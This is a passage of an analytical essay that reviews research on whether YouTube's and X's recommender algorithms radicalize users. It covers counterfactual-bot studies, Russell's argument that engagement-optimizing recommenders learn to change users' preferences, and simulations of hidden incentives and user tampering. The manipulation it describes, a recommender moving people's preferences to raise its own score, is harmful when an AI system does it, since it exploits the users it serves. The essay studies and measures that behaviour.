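*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) is the best attempt so far to separate the recommender's effect from the viewer's own choices. The researchers chose 125 viewing histories of real Americans from late 2021 and 2022, 93 with a mostly far-right news diet and 32 with a centrist one. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four.

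Then the bots split up. One watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed simple rules: always take the top video in the sidebar, take a random sidebar video, or take a random video from the homepage. The researchers scored each video's partisanship by its channel and calculated

$$\text{gap} = y_{\text{person}} - y_{\text{rule}}$$

where $y_{\text{person}}$ is the score for the real person's viewing and $y_{\text{rule}}$ is the score for a bot that followed recommendations. If recommendations push people toward extremes, the rule-following bots should end up with more partisan videos than the person, and the gap for a far-right viewer should be negative. The researchers found the opposite. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the first 60 videos. Each additional far-right video added 0.002 to 0.003, so 20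 more added 0.04 to 0.06, on a scale where the standard deviation is 0.08. Homepage recommendations were the most moderate. The gap did not change over the 60 steps, and tests with far-left viewers gave similar results.

The experiment also helps explain the bursts in the 2021 data. After watching several far-right videos close together, people went on to watch more partisan content than bots that had the same history but then followed recommendations. This suggests that the bursts reflected a change in what the viewers wanted, since the recommendations were milder than what they chose.

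In another experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar's recommendations looked like a centrist's. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. When the bots watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the homepage took longer to adjust but the sidebar did not. A viewer who wants to leave the far right can therefore change the sidebar fairly quickly by watching other things.

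This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube, after 2019, pushed passive viewers toward extreme videos. It is weaker evidence about people who choose what to watch, because the real users made their choices on a site that was already recommending videos to them. The researchers call the gap the user's "preference," but if someone picked the only far-right video in a sidebar of 30, that click counts as preference even though YouTube supplied the option. The experiment compares selective viewers with viewers who accept whatever is recommended, so it can't show what the selective viewers would have watched on a site without recommendations. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, so the experiment could have missed a slower effect.

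### Did the audience come first?

If recommendations don't account for most extreme viewing, the audience may already have existed. Munger and Phillips argue this from supply and demand. On the supply side, YouTube made political video very cheap to produce, since one person with a webcam can make an hour of it in an hour. Creators could also earn money directly from devoted fans, through donations during live streams or monthly payments on sites such as Patreon, where Jordan Peterson once made more than $33,000 a month. Demand came from people whom existing media did not satisfy, some of them isolated or out of work. In this account, they had been watching the closest thing available and switched when something closer to their views appeared. The recommender helps them find it, but it is only one of several features that make YouTube attractive to the far right.

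Their main evidence is that far-right viewing had been falling since mid-2017, well before YouTube began demoting borderline videos in January 2019. In *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*, a reply to an early version of the paper, Horta Ribeiro (2019) wrote that YouTube had banned three of the five most-viewed Alt-right channels in his own data, so the apparent decline could partly reflect missing channels. The browsing records from 2016 to 2019 don't settle the matter, because they show a higher far-right share at the end than at the beginning, which is compatible with a peak in between.

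Horta Ribeiro's larger objection is that supply and demand cannot explain why some commenters moved from milder channels to the Alt-right. He thought they looked more like new recruits than like white supremacists who had finally found the right videos. But people who already held extreme views might have watched milder channels until they found, or someone made, the videos they preferred. The movement of commenters is consistent with both explanations.

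Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, studied whether channels lead their audiences or follow them. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, asking whether they would support groups that broke the law or used violence for a cause they believed in. They then examined the YouTube histories of 52 people whose answers had become much more extreme. When the channels these people favored used angrier language, the group's viewing tended to become angrier about three days later, and the channels also tended to become angrier after the group's viewing did. For two other kinds of language, the channels changed first.

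These results give some support to a supply-led account, but they are fragile. The researchers ran 24 such tests and reported the time lag with the strongest result for each, so chance could explain some of the six that were statistically significant. Most of the channels were news channels, including CNN and Fox News, and events such as the invasion of Ukraine may have influenced both the videos and the viewing. The 52 people's viewing also did not escalate steadily, since the amount of angry language in what they watched fell by more than a quarter over the year in which their views hardened.

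A more serious problem with explaining viewing by preference is that earlier recommendations may have helped form the preference. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues measured hostile sexism almost two years before they recorded anyone's viewing, so the videos people watched in 2020 can't have caused it. But videos from 2016 or 2017 could have, when YouTube was still optimizing for watch time and had not begun to demote borderline content. The researchers acknowledge this and add that people susceptible to such recommendations might already have subscribed by 2020.

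Suppose YouTube recommended a white nationalist channel to Marta, the hypothetical viewer of running videos, in 2017, and she liked it enough to subscribe. By 2020 she scores high on the survey's measure of resentment and watches every new video, often through links from a forum. The browser extension would record a subscriber arriving from outside YouTube, with no sign of a rabbit hole. A bot that copies her history starts after her tastes have changed, so comparing her viewing with the bot's would also point to preference as the cause. Yet without that one recommendation she might have watched none of these videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* similarly notes that the 2020 data do not rule out that recommendations helped introduce viewers to extreme channels.

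Some evidence suggests that not many people followed Marta's path. If YouTube had been converting many viewers before 2019, the far-right audience should have grown as a share of news viewers, and in the 2021 study it did not. YouTube may still have converted a small number of people, which could matter when the whole audience is small. To detect these conversions, researchers would have to follow people from before their first extreme video and record everything YouTube offered them, or assign recommendations at random and measure what people believe and choose afterward.

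## Do recommenders change what people want, and are they rewarded for it?

An experiment that randomly assigns recommendations can show whether they change people. Stuart Russell's argument is mainly about a separate question, which is whether the recommender's objective rewards that change.

### Russell's argument

Russell made the argument in a short passage of *Human Compatible* (2019). It has four steps:

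1. Companies typically design these algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item.
2. Predictable users bring in more money, because the algorithm can give them items they are likely to click.
3. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click.
4. The algorithm therefore learns to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable."

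Russell adds that the algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent." Among the consequences he lists the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of NATO.

The first step is out of date for YouTube, which changed its target from clicks to watch time and then to satisfaction, but the argument works for any target that depends on what users want. The second step needs a qualification, because a user who predictably ignores everything is worth nothing to the company. The third is an empirical claim and could be false. The fourth depends on how the company trains the system.

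Russell treats this as a case of a wrongly specified objective. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. The objective here counts clicks and puts no value on leaving people's minds alone. So a recommender that changes what its users want scores higher than one that serves their existing preferences whenever the change brings more clicks, even if nobody at the company wants radicalized users. Russell would instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behavior. But in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says it is an open problem how to keep even these machines from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A recommender that maximized satisfaction instead of clicks could therefore still be rewarded for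 changing what its users want.

In the same essay, he is more careful about the consequences, writing that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism. But he still states the mechanism as fact, and his only reference for it is a Wired article he co-wrote. He repeated the claim to the Guardian (Davis 2021, *'Yeah, we're spooked'*). In another interview, summarized by getAbstract, Russell gave the example of clickbait, headlines that people tap on and end up disliking. Clickbait shows that clicks are a bad target, but it works without changing what people want.

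### When changing the user pays

An invented example shows when the fourth step holds. A user with mixed tastes clicks a moderate item with probability 0.5 and a partisan item with probability 0.3. Each partisan item shown has a 0.1 chance of making the user permanently partisan, after which they click partisan items with probability 0.7. A myopic recommender always shows the moderate item, because 0.5 is more than 0.3.

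Suppose another recommender shows nothing but partisan items. If $q$ is the chance of conversion per item, its expected number of clicks over $N$ items is

$$0.7N - 0.4 \times \frac{1-(1-q)^N}{q}$$

The first term is what a user who was partisan from the start would click, and the second subtracts the clicks lost before conversion.

| Chance of conversion per partisan item | Items shown | Clicks, always moderate | Clicks, always partisan |
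|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 25 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 25 | 19 |

Showing a partisan item loses 0.2 clicks before the user is converted and gains 0.2 afterwards. If each item has a 0.1 chance of converting the user, conversion takes ten items on average, and the partisan strategy has more expected clicks in total from the 17th item on. If the chance is 0.01, that happens only from the 160th.

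The last row of the table resembles an objection Zach Groff raised in his blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021). Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that existing ones did. He argued that people are hard to change, so any gain from making them more predictable would be swamped by noise and by the larger gain from showing them what they already like.

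Training has to connect a click with an item shown much earlier, but YouTube's ranking system trains on only a few days of records. This is a bigger problem than noise, which a company can reduce by averaging over millions of users.

Groff also distinguished preferences from information. If YouTube shows Marta, the hypothetical viewer of running videos, a channel she has never heard of, she may watch every episode without any change in what she wants. A recommender gains from such introductions, and her viewing history can look just as it would if her tastes had changed.

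One reply to Groff was that it makes no difference whether an algorithm intends to radicalize anyone. Training keeps whichever version scores best, so if changing users raises the score, training can select a version that changes them. That is correct, but it leaves open why that version scored best. Another participant suggested imagining that extreme content had no effect on how predictable people are. If training would still select a recommender that shows extreme content, because people click on it, then any change in the users is a side effect.

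The invented example shows this if we raise the mixed user's chance of clicking a partisan item from 0.3 to 0.6. A myopic recommender will then show only partisan items. Over 50 items it will convert more than 99 percent of users, although training gives it no credit for converting them. A company could remove the incentive in the original example by making its recommender myopic, but that would not prevent the conversions here.

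Making a recommender myopic is also harder than it sounds. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden when it exists but the training method keeps the system from learning to act on it. They tested this with a game in which one move loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next turn. Programs trained to maximize only the current turn's reward mostly avoided the move, as intended. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large groups often learned to make the move, even though the reward for each turn was unchanged.

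Krueger and colleagues repeated the comparison on a simulated news site. Recommenders selected this way became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. Interests changed under every recommender because the researchers had built that into the simulation. Selection increased the change only among recommenders with accuracy above 60 percent. Still, companies do something similar when they run several versions of a recommender for weeks and keep the one with the most engagement. That could favor a version that changes its users, even if each version is myopic.

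### Simulated users

Russell helped test his own argument in a simulation, described in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, with all users starting near 130 degrees. They made users' choices less random around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from users who moved there. Users drifted toward preferences they expected the recommendations to satisfy.

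Carroll and colleagues then scored the items that users chose in three ways. The first score, engagement, is the items' value under the preferences users had when they chose them. The second is the items' value under the users' initial preferences. The third is their value under "natural" preferences, meaning those the users would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
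|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one by moving users to one part of the circle, where they chose items they would originally have found worthless. The myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The version with a penalty added the second and third scores to the objective with equal weight, and its users stayed much closer to where they began.

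They describe the drop in engagement as slight, but it was about 30 percent. YouTube's engineers report changes of a fraction of one percent as worthwhile, so a company would be unlikely to accept such a large drop voluntarily.

Nobody can observe preferences directly on a real platform, so Carroll and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate them before a new recommender goes live. A model learns from records of what earlier recommenders showed and what people picked, and infers the preferences that would explain those choices. It then simulates how those preferences would change under the new recommender. In the tests, the estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the unpenalized one, putting the sum of its three scores at 8.91 when it was actually 6.33. In a safety check, overrating a recommender is worse than underrating it, because a harmful one could be approved.

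The researchers say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting will have this property. The simulation therefore shows that training can lead a system to exploit such an incentive where one exists, but not that YouTube's viewers resemble the simulated users. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) has the same limit because it also used simulated users, whose tastes a standard learning algorithm learned to alter in a simple media recommendation problem.

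It is also unclear which changes should be penalized. Someone who discovers jazz through a good recommendation has moved away from both baselines. Krueger and colleagues warn that removing a system's incentive to change people is different from giving it an incentive to keep them the same, because people should be free to respond to good arguments. Carroll and colleagues agree that a recommender shouldn't try to keep preferences fixed, and offer their baselines only as a cautious first attempt.

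Later work has kept the baseline and changed other parts of the model. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes caps on how far a system may move someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total. Both are measured against what would have happened under a reference system, and the appropriate reference depends on culture and the person's stage of development. Whoever picks the reference therefore makes the hardest decision. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their own preferences. If many real users do this, models that assume passive users will overstate how far a recommender can shift people's preferences.

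None of this shows how often recommenders change what real people want. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* listed political radicalization among the side effects of recommenders, but an update added in October 2021 described the evidence for concrete harms as weak and speculative.

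### Slanted recommendations and political opinions

Liu, Hu and colleagues ran the largest experiment on video recommendations, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and recruited 8,883 Americans for four studies.

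In the first three studies, participants saw a starting video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video for half of the participants, and three did for the rest. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and participants answered questions about the policy a week before and immediately afterward.

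Compared with balanced recommendations, the slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. But people choosing at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because more videos from one side were on offer. So the difference in viewing isn't evidence that anyone's taste in videos had changed.

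Opinions barely changed, and most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions were in the third study. On a scale from 0 for the most liberal answers to 1 for the most conservative, slanted recommendations there made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and produced a 0.05 shift among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The studies were large enough to reliably detect average effects of 0.02 to 0.04.

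Liu and colleagues tested a rabbit hole directly in the fourth study by showing participants a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed at one level. The escalation had no detectable effect. But moderates who watched the liberal side ended up with modestly different views from those who watched the conservative side, so the videos could persuade people.

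These results make rapid conversion unlikely, at least on familiar issues. In the invented example, a conversion chance of 0.1 per item would make 41 percent of people partisan after five partisan videos, which would be hard to miss. A chance of 0.01 would convert about 5 percent, and comparing two like-minded recommendations with three could easily fail to reveal that. But at that rate, converting people increases the recommender's total reward only after 160 items.

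The studies provide less evidence about the cases that worry critics most. For ethical reasons, the researchers avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine skepticism, and they say they can't rule out effects from months of exposure or effects on a small, susceptible group. Their recommendations also weren't based on each person's viewing history.

They did find large effects on viewing time, but in both directions. Among moderates, slanted recommendations increased viewing time by 7.3 minutes after a liberal starting video in one study, and reduced it by 4.9 minutes after a conservative one in another. A recommender trained on watch time would learn from this to slant recommendations for some people and balance them for others.

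### Experiments on X

Two field experiments on X lasted longer and used people's own feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, measured feelings toward political opponents. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder X's algorithmic feed as it loaded. A language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts down for some participants and added them for others for seven days, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

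Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.11 degrees (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered it by 2.48 (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American partisan animosity. Those are large effects for one week, but both intervals come close to zero, and the last survey was the day after the experiment ended. Participants also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through the more hostile feed, but those effects had disappeared by the final survey.

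The experiment is also relevant to the third step of Russell's argument. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Changing the number of hostile posts had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. The group that saw more of them had a repost rate of 1.07 percent, compared with 0.52 percent in its control group, but this difference could be due to chance. If people who dislike their opponents more are also more profitable users, the experiment was too small or too short to show it.

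Piccardi and colleagues did the reordering themselves, so their result shows what a ranking can do to people's feelings, not what X's own ranking does. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's engagement-based timeline with its chronological one, before the platform was renamed X. Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets the algorithm had picked. However, the researchers asked about each tweet individually and say it is unclear whether the effect lasts.

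Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own algorithm for longer. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. They found an effect on opinions, but none on party identification or feelings toward the other party.

The effect appeared only among the 1,206 people who used the chronological feed before the experiment. Those who switched to the algorithm moved to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively. Moving to the right is not the same as becoming more extreme, but Republicans and independents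 accounted for most of the change, and the effect on views of the investigations seemed to be concentrated among Trump's more loyal supporters.

People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed didn't move back politically. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm influences whom people follow. Among people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm, 11.7 percent followed at least one conservative account at the end, against 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who follows an activist keeps seeing the activist's posts after turning the algorithm off. This could also explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Another possibility is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed react differently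 from everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

Of the outcomes in these experiments, whom people choose to follow comes closest to a preference for content. The evidence is thin, because the researchers could examine the accounts followed by only 556 people who began on the chronological feed, and the gap between 11.7 and 8.0 percent amounts to about ten people. Groff's distinction also applies, since the algorithm may have either given these people a new taste for conservative activists or introduced them to activists they would always have liked.

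Switching to the algorithm both shifted opinions and raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, which fits Russell's argument. But the algorithm also showed more entertainment and picked posts with nearly five times as many likes, which could explain the extra engagement even if nobody's opinions had changed. The objective would reward the change in opinion only if that change made people use X more, and the experiment did not test whether it did.
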